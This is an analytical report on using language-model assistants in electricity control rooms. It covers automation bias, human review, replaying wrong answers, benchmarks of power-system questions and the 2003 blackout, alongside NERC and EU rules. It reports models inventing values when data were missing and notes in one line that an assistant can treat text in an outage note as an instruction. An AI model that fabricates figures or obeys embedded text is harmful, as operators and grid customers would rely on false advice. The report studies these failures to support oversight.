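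The first experiment by Jones and colleagues tested 123 undergraduates on two-option questions so hard that a separate group of students got only 47% right. People who are close to guessing have little reason to resist confident advice, whereas a dispatcher knows the local grid well. Research on control rooms has a similar limitation. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of support for operators of a simulated chemical plant, but most of the 92 participants were master's students, and the average age was 25.

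Doctors are a better comparison because, like dispatchers, they train for a long time and make consequential decisions under time limits. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial worked from written cases, while a dispatcher has live measurements, colleagues in the room and a telephone. A dispatcher may also face several problems at once and have less time for each than the roughly 12 minutes those doctors had per case. Because of these differences, the medical experiments are poor evidence of how often a dispatcher would accept a wrong answer, though they are good evidence that training and experience do not remove automation bias.

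### Explanations, sources and statements of confidence

A language model usually gives reasons with its answer, and these can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers.

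It is less certain whether fluent wording adds to this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies in the review had not tested directly. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer. But the model can also answer objections in a conversation, so this result does not isolate the effect of fluency.

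An explanation is more useful when the operator can check it easily. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer took much less effort than solving the problem. If an assistant explains how it calculated that losing line A would put 525 megawatts on line C, an operator can check the sum in seconds. But if it explains that nearby generators will hold the voltage up, the operator would need to run another simulation to check, and the explanation may only reassure them.

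In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But Kim and colleagues cite another study in which participants rarely clicked on the links to sources. In a control room, a citation should open the relevant passage beside the answer, because an operator in an emergency is unlikely to search a long procedure.

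Statements of confidence help in some forms but not in others. A developer can also show the operator an argument for a different answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with a language-model assistant, giving supporting reasons to users who trusted it too little and opposing reasons to those who trusted it highly. Over-reliance among the trusting users fell from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance among the doubtful ones fell from 65% to 44%. These are worthwhile improvements, but both problems remained common.

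### Operators who trust too little

People who know control rooms may object that dispatchers are more likely to ignore a new tool than to follow it. Dispatchers are trained to verify, and many have used software that raised false alarms. The ACAT participant fits this description, as do the RC West staff who doubted a correct warning in Wyoming after many false ones.

Ignoring a tool can also lead to worse results. In one ACAT scenario, the participant was scored on how much he changed the grid, with lower scores being better. He scored 369 on his first attempt without the tool, 285 on a repeat without it, and 182 with it, yet he still trusted the procedures more. In another scenario, he simulated a plan that removed every violation. He then left out one switching action because he was confident that the grid did not need it, and some violations remained.

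Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 doctors, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes in detail. Doctors scored a median of 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected correct advice, or they may not have known how to use the model well.

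Some evidence from everyday work also suggests that users do not simply copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so the doctors were probably not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This comparison does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

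Telling operators to be more sceptical is not enough, because they may then reject correct warnings. Their trust needs to match how reliable the AI assistant is on each task, since an operator may trust the same assistant too much on one task and too little on another.

### What a person's approval adds

Developers of grid assistants usually promise that a person will make the final decision. However, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which people kept formal authority but became complacent and deferred to software.

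Suppose an assistant makes 20 recommendations a shift and 1% are wrong. The operator will see a wrong one about once in five shifts, after roughly a hundred correct ones, and may well have stopped looking closely by then. Over 100 shifts, the assistant will make 20 wrong recommendations. If operators caught them as often as the very experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions, about 11 would get through. Requiring operator approval would prevent some harm, but far less than a plan would predict if it assumed careful review every time.

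The operator also needs evidence that did not come from the assistant. To judge a proposal about line C, the operator needs to see the present flow on each line, the limits, the age of the data and the result of conventional contingency analysis, all labelled with familiar names. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant that would warn the operator when it has little confidence in its next action, so the operator can prepare to take over.

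*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the human reviewer as a limited resource that becomes congested. If a proposal arrives every two minutes and a proper check takes three, the operator will have checked only ten of 15 proposals when the 30 minutes for making the grid N-1 secure run out, and will need another 15 minutes to check the rest. The software should therefore limit proposals to the number the operator can check, and put the most urgent first.

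Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) observed operators in two sessions at TenneT for *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. As the moment for action approached, time pressure grew and forecast uncertainty shrank. Human review is therefore a stronger safeguard in next-day outage planning, such as CAISO's work with Genie, than in an emergency. In planning, the reviewer could also record a judgement before seeing the assistant's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as one way to reduce over-reliance. In an emergency, fixed limits on what the software can do are more dependable than a hurried approval.

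### Practice without the tool

An operator who takes over from an assistant has to remember how to do the work. Amazu and colleagues describe the "out of the loop" problem, in which people spend long periods watching automation and then suddenly have to act when it fails. Language models could extend this problem from operating equipment to diagnosing faults and searching procedures. There is still little direct evidence of lost skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may weaken their diagnostic reasoning, but it draws partly on opinion articles and surveys. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office-type work in which people who received fluent assistance felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

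Regular drills with the assistant switched off can keep operators in practice and show how long the work takes without it. A team that needs 25 minutes to secure the grid by hand will exceed the 30-minute limit if it takes ten minutes to notice that the assistant has failed.

The scenarios need to change from one drill to the next. When the ACAT participant repeated three scenarios without the tool, his times fell from 462–591 seconds to 150–194 seconds. Practice clearly made him faster, but he was also learning the answers, and he later solved one of the three scenarios from memory.

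Switching the assistant off does not teach operators to notice when it is wrong, so some drills should leave it running with a stale breaker status or a plausible but bad recommendation, and have a colleague phone in with the correct information. In the example above, one such drill gives an operator as much experience of wrong advice as five ordinary shifts. It also provides the quick feedback that led participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues to stop relying on a bad adviser.

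Automation bias takes a different form with control-room assistants. FirstEnergy's alarm processor misled operators by failing to issue alarms, but an assistant can also recommend the wrong action and give a convincing reason for it. Nobody knows how often dispatchers would accept such advice, because neither the ACAT nor the GridOptions study was designed to test this. Until someone tests it, a utility should count human approval as a safeguard only where the operator has separate evidence, enough time to use it and recent practice working without the assistant.

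## Failures that do not carry over, and errors that are new

The 2003 alarm failure had one technical cause, a race condition that engineers could remove. GE reproduced it in its laboratory and sent every XA/21 customer the same patch. The Register reported that the package included a program for repairing damaged alarm logs, and that GE offered to help all customers install it, even those without a current support contract. Developers cannot remove a language model's wrong answers with a patch in the same way.

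### Why a model's errors are hard to remove

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers, called parameters, set during training. An engineer tracing a wrong answer has no faulty line of code to find, and the model may make the mistake with one wording of a question but not another.

Suppose the three lines into the city each have a normal rating of 500 megawatts and an emergency rating of 550, and that losing line A would put 525 on line C. One operator asks the model "Would losing A overload C?" and another asks "Can C cope if we lose A?" Both get the answer yes, because the model uses the normal rating for the first question and the emergency rating for the second. The developers can correct the second answer by adding an instruction to always use the normal rating, but this may make the model wrong about how much load C can carry for a few minutes after a fault. Even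 if they test hundreds of wordings, operators will use others.

The software around the model is easier to repair. If the wrong answer came from a stale record or a faulty tool, engineers can fix that part permanently. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, showed how much this software matters by running the same models in two agent programs. One model, GLM-4.6, averaged 0.78 out of 1 on power engineering tasks in the first program and 0.44 in the second, so investigators have to determine which part failed before blaming the model.

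### Replaying a wrong answer

An assistant often gives a different answer when asked the same question again. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing agents, gives several reasons. A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. The data its tools read may have changed, and the agent may repeat a step a different number of times. If an assistant wrongly reported at 15:10 that a line was in service, and somebody corrected the record at 15:30, an investigator who asks at 16:00 will get the right answer.

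The provider may also have changed the model or the servers it runs on. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, quotes a typical engineer's complaint: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." The utility therefore has to save the evidence when the assistant gives the answer.

| What to save | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| The operator's exact words and the earlier conversation | Whether the wording or a previous answer misled the model |
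| The developers' prompt, the model version and its settings, and the hosting software version | Whether a change came before the error |
| The documents and readings the model received, with their time stamps | Whether it had the right data |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and full results | Whether the error arose before, during or after the calculation |
| The answer as displayed, and what the operator did next | What the operator saw and approved |

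Saving only part of this record can make it look more complete than it is. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool that records the model, its settings and a hash of every prompt and response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. By default the tool saves the hashes but not the full text, to limit how much data it stores. A hash can prove that a saved prompt is the one the model received, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from it. A utility therefore needs to save the full text, and to protect it because it will contain sensitive details of the grid.

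With complete records, engineers can do something close to GE's laboratory test. *Chronicle* describes a method that gives the agent program the recorded responses of the model and tools instead of calling them again. The method reproduced six recorded failures identically in each of 20 repetitions. Engineers can then change one part, such as adding a check on line ratings, and run only that part while everything else comes from the recording. If the check stops the wrong answer, they can keep the replay as a permanent test for that incident.

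But the recording cannot show why the model wrote what it did, or how often it would do so again. To measure the frequency, engineers have to run the model many times, as in regression testing. A mistake that it makes 2% of the time has only a one in three chance of appearing in 20 runs, so an investigator who asks once and gets the right answer should not conclude that the operator misremembered. The old model must also still be available for these runs. GE needed eight weeks to find its bug, and a cloud provider could retire a model in that time.

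Conventional software can be hard to investigate too. Some utilities in NERC's records installed a supplier's patch and never learned what had been wrong. But the supplier could examine the code, and a customer could keep a copy of the old program to test.

### When the assistant stops working

FirstEnergy lost the tool its operators relied on most. A complete breakdown of an assistant like GridCompanion, which works beside the normal displays, is mostly an inconvenience because operators still have the alarms, SCADA and contingency analysis.

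Designers can keep this advantage even when a model handles alerts. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a cybersecurity system in which ordinary rules decide how serious an alert is and which response plan applies. A language model then receives the alert and adds explanation and advice. If the model is unavailable, the system continues with the same decision. In a control room built this way, an alarm would sound at its usual priority whether or not a summary arrived.

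The advantage will shrink if utilities reorganise their control rooms around the assistant. Kroposki lists reducing the number of displays and automating outage studies, at a rate of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, among the proposed uses of eGridGPT, and expects future control rooms to automate more of their work in emergencies. An engineer who needs five minutes to set up and read each study by hand could do six in 30 minutes. The utility can avoid much of this problem by keeping a way for engineers to start the conventional analysis program directly, since it can run 1,000 cases without a language model.

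Staff cuts can make an assistant essential even if the software doesn't change. CAISO's outage reviews take about 40 staff hours a day. If a grid operator with the same workload cut its review staff to 10 hours a day because an assistant did the rest, each day without the assistant would leave 30 hours of reviews undone. The assistant is no longer optional once the remaining staff cannot finish the necessary work in time without it. Before removing a display or a job, a utility should therefore measure how long that work takes with the assistant off.

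### Invented facts

Fabrication is the main error that language-model assistants add to those of the older software. The older programs could miscalculate, or calculate correctly from bad data, but they did not make up a switching procedure when the real one was missing. A language model can do this because it produces probable text whether or not it has the facts. Rojas and colleagues point out that it writes correct and incorrect numbers in the same format and with equally confident wording, so an operator cannot tell them apart by reading.

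*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 power system questions designed to be difficult. Three were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. Anyone can download the other seven: Qwen3.5 27B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Nemo and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. None of the ten could use tools, search for documents or run code. Together they got 787 of 2,000 answers right, or 39.35%.

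| Type of question | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a value or the best decision | 31% | 60% |
| Working out which equipment connects to which | 30% | 70% |
| Finding breaches of operating limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| Judging whether a premise is true | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Judging whether there is enough information to answer | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| Overall | 39.35% | 73.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of models. Six of the ten have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so they can run on modest local hardware but are much weaker than the best models. GPT-5.4's 73.5% is a better guide to what a utility could buy, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The small models still matter because utilities that want to keep their data on site may choose one.

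The 39.35% also includes arithmetic slips, so it is not a rate of invention. The clearest evidence of invention comes from 21 questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. One gives the size of the voltage at each end of a line and asks which way the power flows, but the direction depends on the relative timing of the two voltages, which the question leaves out. The models handled the 21 questions correctly only 41% of the time, compared with 78% for the answerable questions in the same category. The models were not told that they could decline to answer, and telling them might have helped.

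When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified layouts of the test grids, it answered 39 of the 40 questions about connections correctly, up from 28 without them. Most of its earlier errors came from trying to remember standard grids that researchers share. A utility's own layout is usually confidential, so a model is even less likely to have learned it in training, and an assistant should always look it up.

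### Agents that can calculate

Tools also help with calculation. In a separate experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose the best places for small generators on 40 local networks. Alone, it found the best answer for 8 networks. When it could test ten proposals with a power flow solver, two at a time, and learn from the results, it found the best answer for 28. A simple rule using the same solver found the best answer for 22, taking a fraction of a second per network, while GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes. But the rule's answers were further from the best on average, so the model contributed something beyond access to the solver.

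Agents that write and run their own code can do very well on small problems. Trashchenkov gave three of them one new case from each of 41 kinds of task, such as calculating fault currents or setting protective relays. Codex, running GPT-5.5, got a perfect score on 40 and Cursor's agent on all 41. In one case all three agents disagreed with the answer key about a fault's location. They were right, and the error came from a bug in the marking program. But the cases involved only a few buses, and none required professional grid software.

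Agents are less reliable at choosing what to calculate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the 20 worst double outages on a 39-bus grid. There were 1,035 possible pairs, and each agent could test only 80 with the solver. GPT-5.5 tested every outage it reported, but it found only 30% of the worst 20 on average, and its results varied widely between operating conditions. Simply testing the pairs that carried the most power found 52%. A check for invented numbers would have found no fault with GPT-5.5's list, but an operator who relied on it would have missed most of the worst outages.

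Agents also make errors after finding the right evidence. In *PowerBench*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models search tools and Python to answer questions about synthetic equipment records. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 74.2%. It correctly answered 85–89% of questions about single devices but only 48.7% of those that required comparing several. On one set of single-device questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved 96% of the necessary evidence and still got half the answers wrong.

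The difference between 39.35% and 74.2% does not measure the benefit of tools, because the two tests used different questions and models. The before-and-after comparisons with GPT-5.4 are better evidence. They show large improvements, but many errors remain on the harder task.

Giving a language model access to tools does not by itself stop it from making up numbers. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues observed that leaving all calculations to scripts effectively prevented made-up numbers, but they did not measure this. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) measured it in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, using a small model connected to a simulation of the Greek grid. Without extra controls, only 107 of 273 answers contained figures that the tools supported. When the requested data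 did not exist, the model made up values in all 30 test runs.

In their full design, the model names a result but never writes the number itself. Ordinary software inserts the value with its unit and time. All 199 answers in the same set of tests then had supported figures. This design removes a whole class of errors, and it worked with all four models they tried. But it cannot correct a bad choice of calculation. In a longer series of 590 runs, 11 of the system's 32 failures came from choosing the wrong tool or inputs.

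An assistant can also wrongly treat text in the data it reads, such as a note on an outage request, as an instruction.

### What an assistant might have caught in 2003

Some of the best evidence available to FirstEnergy on 14 August 2003 came from telephone calls, which its EMS could not use. A language model can use transcripts of such calls. With one, FirstEnergy could have had an assistant that read the calls as text and took breaker readings directly from SCADA, which was still collecting them accurately.

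When AEP called at 14:32 about the Star–South Canton line, the line had already reclosed. An assistant that checked only the line's present status would have reported it in service and made the operators more confident in their mistake. If it had checked the history of the breakers, it might have found a trip with no matching alarm, 33 minutes before Harding–Chamberlin failed. But the system could have missed such a brief event if it took readings only every few seconds or minutes.

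AEP's second call, at 15:19, offered a better chance to find an outage. Star–South Canton was in service again, but Harding–Chamberlin had been out for 14 minutes. An assistant that responded by checking for lines that were out without an alarm would have found Harding–Chamberlin 13 minutes before Hanna–Juniper tripped. The operators would then have had 47 minutes before the cascade instead of the 24 they had after 15:42. The assistant could also have combined information from calls to different desks, which nobody at FirstEnergy did in time.

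An ordinary program could have done much of this without a language model. By comparing breaker status with the alarm log every minute, it could have reported the Harding–Chamberlin trip by about 15:07, without waiting for a call. A language-model assistant's particular strength would have been matching vague or mistaken reports to equipment, such as the tree crew's report that named the wrong line. With access only to the alarm list, the assistant might well have supported the operators' belief that nothing was wrong.

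There seems to be no published study in which a language model works through a past grid disturbance as it unfolded, so nobody knows how well one would have done. The closest work comes from nuclear power. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020) describes a logic program, with no language model, that processed the event history of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The program took about 30 minutes to work through the first 142 minutes of the accident and identified actions that the operators should have taken much earlier. But its developers already knew how the accident had gone, which makes it easier to write rules that fit.

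Grid researchers have used made-up failures or questions about past events. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) tests a restoration assistant on randomly generated failures. PNNL's *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026) turns questions about past heatwaves and cold spells into database queries that a person can inspect, but the model does not have to respond to an event as it develops. The confidentiality agreements that Choi describes may be one reason for the lack of replays of real events.

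The 2003 blackout would be a good first test case because the Task Force published the times of the failures and the contents of many of the calls. A fair test would give the model each piece of information only when it became available. Models have probably read about the blackout in training, so the testers would have to change the names, times and layout of the grid. They would also need to include ordinary cases in which the alarms work and the caller is mistaken, because an assistant that distrusted the alarms after every call would have been right in 2003 but unhelpful on most other days.

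## The rules written after the blackout and how far they reach AI

In 2003, no US federal law required FirstEnergy to follow NERC's operating policies. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed seven violations that occurred on 14 August, but NERC had no power to fine anyone. NERC also depended on the industry it oversaw for its budget of $13 million a year, which came from dues that utilities and other companies paid to regional councils. Reliability rules are now mandatory, and several respond directly to what went wrong in Ohio. They deal well with an alarm processor that stops, but much less well with an AI assistant that keeps running and omits an alarm.

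### Forty-six recommendations

The Task Force made 46 recommendations in April 2004. Fourteen concerned institutions, 17 supported and extended steps that NERC had ordered that February, 13 concerned physical and computer security, and two concerned Canadian nuclear plants. The first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory. The Task Force called reliability legislation in Congress the single most important step for the United States.

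NERC told FirstEnergy to run a full contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes, to install every known fix for the XA/21, and to set up a way to cut demand around Cleveland and Akron by 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes. MISO had until 30 June 2004 to give its operators a live view of every line in its area, with alarms for critical outages. The Task Force added that IT staff at both organisations must not change the monitoring tools' performance without the operators' knowledge and consent. It also wanted governments to require every XA/21 user in the two countries to consult GE about the alarm bug.

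The recommendations on IT drew on interviews at several companies. Some had no clear procedures for testing, installing or backing up EMS software, and one had let its maintenance contracts lapse or go out of date. Some IT staff could not diagnose faults in the systems they looked after. A few control areas left their EMS out of their risk assessments because they regarded it as a "black box", but a system that nobody on site understands needs more scrutiny. A utility could easily make the same mistake with a language model.

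The Task Force also asked for standing hotlines, so that everyone involved in an emergency would hear the same information at once instead of through separate calls. And it asked for recorders synchronised by satellite, because investigators had spent months matching thousands of records from clocks that were out of sync.

The Task Force proposed that independent experts test and certify every EMS and SCADA system each year, because it saw these systems as the nerve centres of the grid. NERC's standards now require companies to run various tests of their own, but they don't require yearly outside certification. A utility can therefore put an AI assistant into its control room without any independent body having tested it.

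### Fifteen years to an alarm rule

The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 added a section to the Federal Power Act under which a single organisation writes reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC gave NERC this role in 2006, and the first standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. By 2024, the system covered more than 1,800 companies and included over 100 standards, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a submission to the US Department of Energy. The law excludes local distribution networks, so an AI assistant that works only on one of those is outside NERC's authority.

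Rules for real-time tools took much longer. A NERC task force surveyed the industry's tools and reported in 2008, and the project to write the standards is numbered 2009-02. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* shows that the organization was still collecting objections in January 2016, when about 69 companies responded to a draft. FERC approved the standards later that year, and they took effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after FirstEnergy's alarms stopped.

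The two short standards that resulted are TOP-010-1(i), which applies to transmission operators and balancing authorities, and NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)*, which applies to reliability coordinators. Both require an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. In its notes, NERC gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples and advises a design in which a stalled processor cannot also stall the monitor. Companies must also have a procedure for judging the quality of their real-time data, showing that quality to operators and correcting problems. A similar requirement covers the quality of the analysis behind their grid assessments, and would apply to MISO's unsolved state estimator.

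Neither standard lists the tools a control room must have. This makes them flexible enough to cover an assistant in principle, but leaves each company to decide what counts as part of its alarm processor.

### What operators have to do every half hour

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, or TOP-001-6, contains most of the duties that matter on an ordinary shift. Each transmission operator must ensure that somebody carries out a "Real-time Assessment" at least once every 30 minutes, and must act on any breach of limits the assessment shows. If two organisations have different limits for the same equipment, operators must use the stricter one. In 2003 this rule would have settled the disagreement over the Sammis–Star line in favour of the lower rating.

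The standard also gives operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring tools, much as the Task Force wanted. Links for exchanging real-time data need redundant equipment on separate routes, and the company has to test the redundancy every 90 days and start repairs within two hours if a test fails. But this requirement only covers equipment inside the main control centre, so two telecom routes could still meet in a building across town.

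Operators must also tell their reliability coordinator, and any neighbours they know to be affected, about an unplanned loss of monitoring or assessment capabilities that lasts 30 minutes or more. If these rules had applied to FirstEnergy, a working alarm monitor would have alerted its operators to the stalled processor soon after 14:14. By 14:44 they would have had to warn MISO and the affected neighbours, 21 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. AEP would then have had much less reason to doubt its own evidence when FirstEnergy reported no alarms.

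NERC defines a Real-time Assessment as an evaluation, using real-time data, of present conditions and of what would happen after a further failure. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. Its advice in *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes this as a human assessment of results from the state estimator, contingency analysis and other sources. NERC's definition does not specify a human, so a company might argue that an assistant that reads the results every five minutes and reports "no violations" has performed the assessment. Under ReliabilityFirst's reading, the assistant has only supplied some of the information for it.

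Operators do not need advanced software to comply with the real-time assessment rule. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments*, guidance on an earlier version of the rule, covers how to do the assessment after losing contingency analysis or even the whole energy management system (EMS). A control room that has practised this can also manage without an AI assistant.

### Backup centres, repeated instructions and cybersecurity

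EOP-008 requires a company to have a backup for its control centre that can take over fully within two hours, and to test it every year. The main and backup functions must not depend on each other, which guards against common-cause failure, but this rule covers only the functions a company needs to comply with NERC's standards. A company that regards its AI assistant as a convenience can therefore run the same model at both sites, or give it no backup at all.

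Under COM-002, a person who receives an operator's order by telephone repeats it back, and the operator confirms it or issues it again. This catches misheard words but not mistaken orders. If an AI assistant drafts an instruction to open the wrong breaker and the operator reads it out, the field crew will repeat it accurately and everyone will have followed the rule. TOP-001 also obliges companies that receive such an order to carry it out, whoever or whatever drafted it, unless they physically cannot or doing so would break safety, equipment or legal requirements.

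If the assistant sends the command directly to a power plant, there may be nobody to repeat it back. COM-002's repeat-back rule covers spoken orders between two people, so it doesn't apply to a message sent by software.

The cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, apply to computers whose failure or misuse could harm grid operation within 15 minutes. An assistant that filters live alarms could well meet that test, but one that reviews next week's outage requests probably would not. For the more important systems covered, companies must keep a record of the installed software and its versions, authorise changes to it and check that the changes have not weakened security.

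Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post from a consultancy, points out a weakness in this rule. A supplier can update a model in a way that changes how the tool behaves without changing anything on the company's recorded list of software. The consultancy sells compliance services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the argument is sound for a model that runs in the cloud. For example, the program on the control-room computer could stay at version 4.2 while a different model answers its requests. The company would still be following the rule, even if nobody had tested the new model on an alarm flood.

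### An alarm missing for 40 minutes

Suppose a critical line trips at 14:00. SCADA records it, and the alarm processor issues an alarm. An AI assistant groups the alarm with 60 others and leaves it out of the summary. At 14:40 a neighbouring utility calls to ask about the line, and the operators learn that it has tripped. No customer has lost power, and the line is the only equipment out of service.

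The answer depends partly on where the assistant sits.

| Duty | Operators also have the full alarm list | Operators receive alarms only through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Notify operators that the alarm processor has failed (TOP-010) | Does not apply, because the processor is working | Unclear |
| Assess the grid every 30 minutes (TOP-001) | Applies | Applies |
| Tell the reliability coordinator about a loss of monitoring lasting 30 minutes (TOP-001) | Probably does not apply | Arguably applies, once somebody knows |
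| Report a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting 30 minutes (EOP-004) | Does not apply | Does not apply while operators can use SCADA |
| Report a cybersecurity incident (CIP-008) | Does not apply without signs of an attack | Does not apply without signs of an attack |

The half-hourly assessment is the best protection. Assessments may be no more than 30 minutes apart, so at least one must fall within the 40 minutes. If it uses SCADA data and ordinary contingency analysis, the line will appear as out of service and the operators can find the omission by 14:30. If the operator instead asks the assistant whether anything has changed, the assessment can repeat the omission. Even a good assessment may come too late, since in 2003 the Hanna–Juniper line failed 26 minutes after the Harding–Chamberlin line.

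An auditor would have trouble noticing a poor assessment, because TOP-001 accepts dated logs and checklists as evidence that a company performed its assessments on time. In this case the log would have an entry at 14:25, perhaps with a tick beside "no violations". The SCADA archive would confirm that the company was collecting data from every line, and together these records would make it look as if the company had monitored its grid throughout.

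The right-hand column lists the duty to notify operators as uncertain because the standards do not define "alarm processor" in enough detail. The term could mean only the conventional program, which worked, or everything that turns a change on the grid into a signal the operator receives, which would include the assistant. Under the broader meaning, the company has to decide whether omitting one alarm in 61 is a failure, because the standards do not cover that either. Even if it is a failure, a heartbeat would not have detected it.

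The duty to tell the reliability coordinator raises a similar difficulty. It covers "outages" of monitoring capabilities, and that word fits stopped software much better than software that has made a mistake. Under the broader reading, the company would have to call its coordinator at 14:40, ten minutes after the loss passed the 30-minute mark, because it could not have reported the loss before knowing about it.

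EOP-004 would not require a report to NERC, because the operators could still see and control every breaker through SCADA. Under the same wording, FirstEnergy's loss of alarms would probably not have needed a report on its own, although the blackout certainly would have. NERC's voluntary event analysis programme is wider and includes losses of monitoring or control that significantly affect operators' ability to make decisions for at least 30 minutes. A company could reasonably submit the missing alarm under that heading. If it chose not to, only the company and the neighbour who telephoned would need to know. NERC's outage figures could therefore look excellent even if assistants regularly dropped alarms that year.

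### NERC's view of AI

NERC has so far written about AI in operations mainly as an opportunity. Its April 2024 submission to the Department of Energy lists possible uses in state estimation, voltage control, fault diagnosis and restoration after a blackout. Its opening examples of risk are the extra demand for electricity and the possible need for stronger cybersecurity, but not wrong or incomplete advice to operators. NERC called its list of uses preliminary and disclosed in a footnote that it had consulted some AI-generated information in choosing them.

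NERC suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators perform the tasks of senior ones, which would help with a shortage of skilled staff. This benefit deserves more caution than it received, because less experienced people are also worse at resisting bad advice, as the inexperienced radiologists were in the mammogram experiment. A utility that uses an assistant to fill senior posts with junior staff would therefore weaken its main check on the assistant.

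NERC also considered using AI to monitor compliance, with its staff reviewing whatever the software flagged. As with outage reviews in California, a person may never see what the software misses.

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations the same year, and CISA and its foreign partners issued guidance in December 2025, but neither binds utilities. Under the CISA guidance, owners of critical infrastructure should understand the risks of AI, consider whether each use in a control system is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in safety, security and human oversight. These are sensible aims, and the guidance's warning against letting language models make safety decisions is unusually direct.

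### New York's inventory

State regulators can regulate systems that NERC's standards don't cover, including local distribution. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 17 September. The order gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every use of AI in their operations and disclose the policies that govern it. The commission plans to compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

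Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the commission's list of concerns, which includes hallucinations, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". The known uses it describes are outside the control room. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, listed customer service, inspections and mapping as uses, and the New York Power Authority has used AI on drone data to manage vegetation.

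The inventory's usefulness will depend on how it defines AI. The order covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Conventional contingency analysis predicts what would happen after a failure, so a literal reader might include software that utilities have used for decades. The same reader might leave out an assistant that only summarises alarms, since a summary is arguably none of the three, although choosing which alarms to omit is in practice a decision. The commission would learn more by asking which programs process measurements before the operator sees them.

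An inventory also cannot show whether a utility could investigate a mistake. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but it is plausible because none of the NERC standards described above specifically requires the full records that a reconstruction needs. In 2004 the Task Force asked for synchronised recorders to address the same kind of problem with electrical equipment.

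### Electricity supply under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and set binding rules for some uses of AI in electricity supply. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if its developer intends it as a "safety component" in managing and operating electricity supply. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed.

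An assistant that filters alarms for a transmission control room could fit this definition. One that helps staff find a procedure is a harder case, and the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The developer makes the initial judgement, which gives it a reason to call its product "decision support for convenience" rather than an "alarm filter", even if operators come to use it to filter alarms.

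For high-risk systems, the Act requires the developer to manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, and build in automatic logging. The company using the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The system must also be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, and the Act mentions automation bias as a concern here. These duties cover much of what the American standards lack, but the logs may not be complete enough to reproduce a wrong answer.

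The reporting duty would probably not cover the 40-minute omission. Developers must report serious incidents, which for infrastructure means a serious and irreversible disruption of its management or operation. An omitted alarm that someone finds in time does not cause such a disruption.

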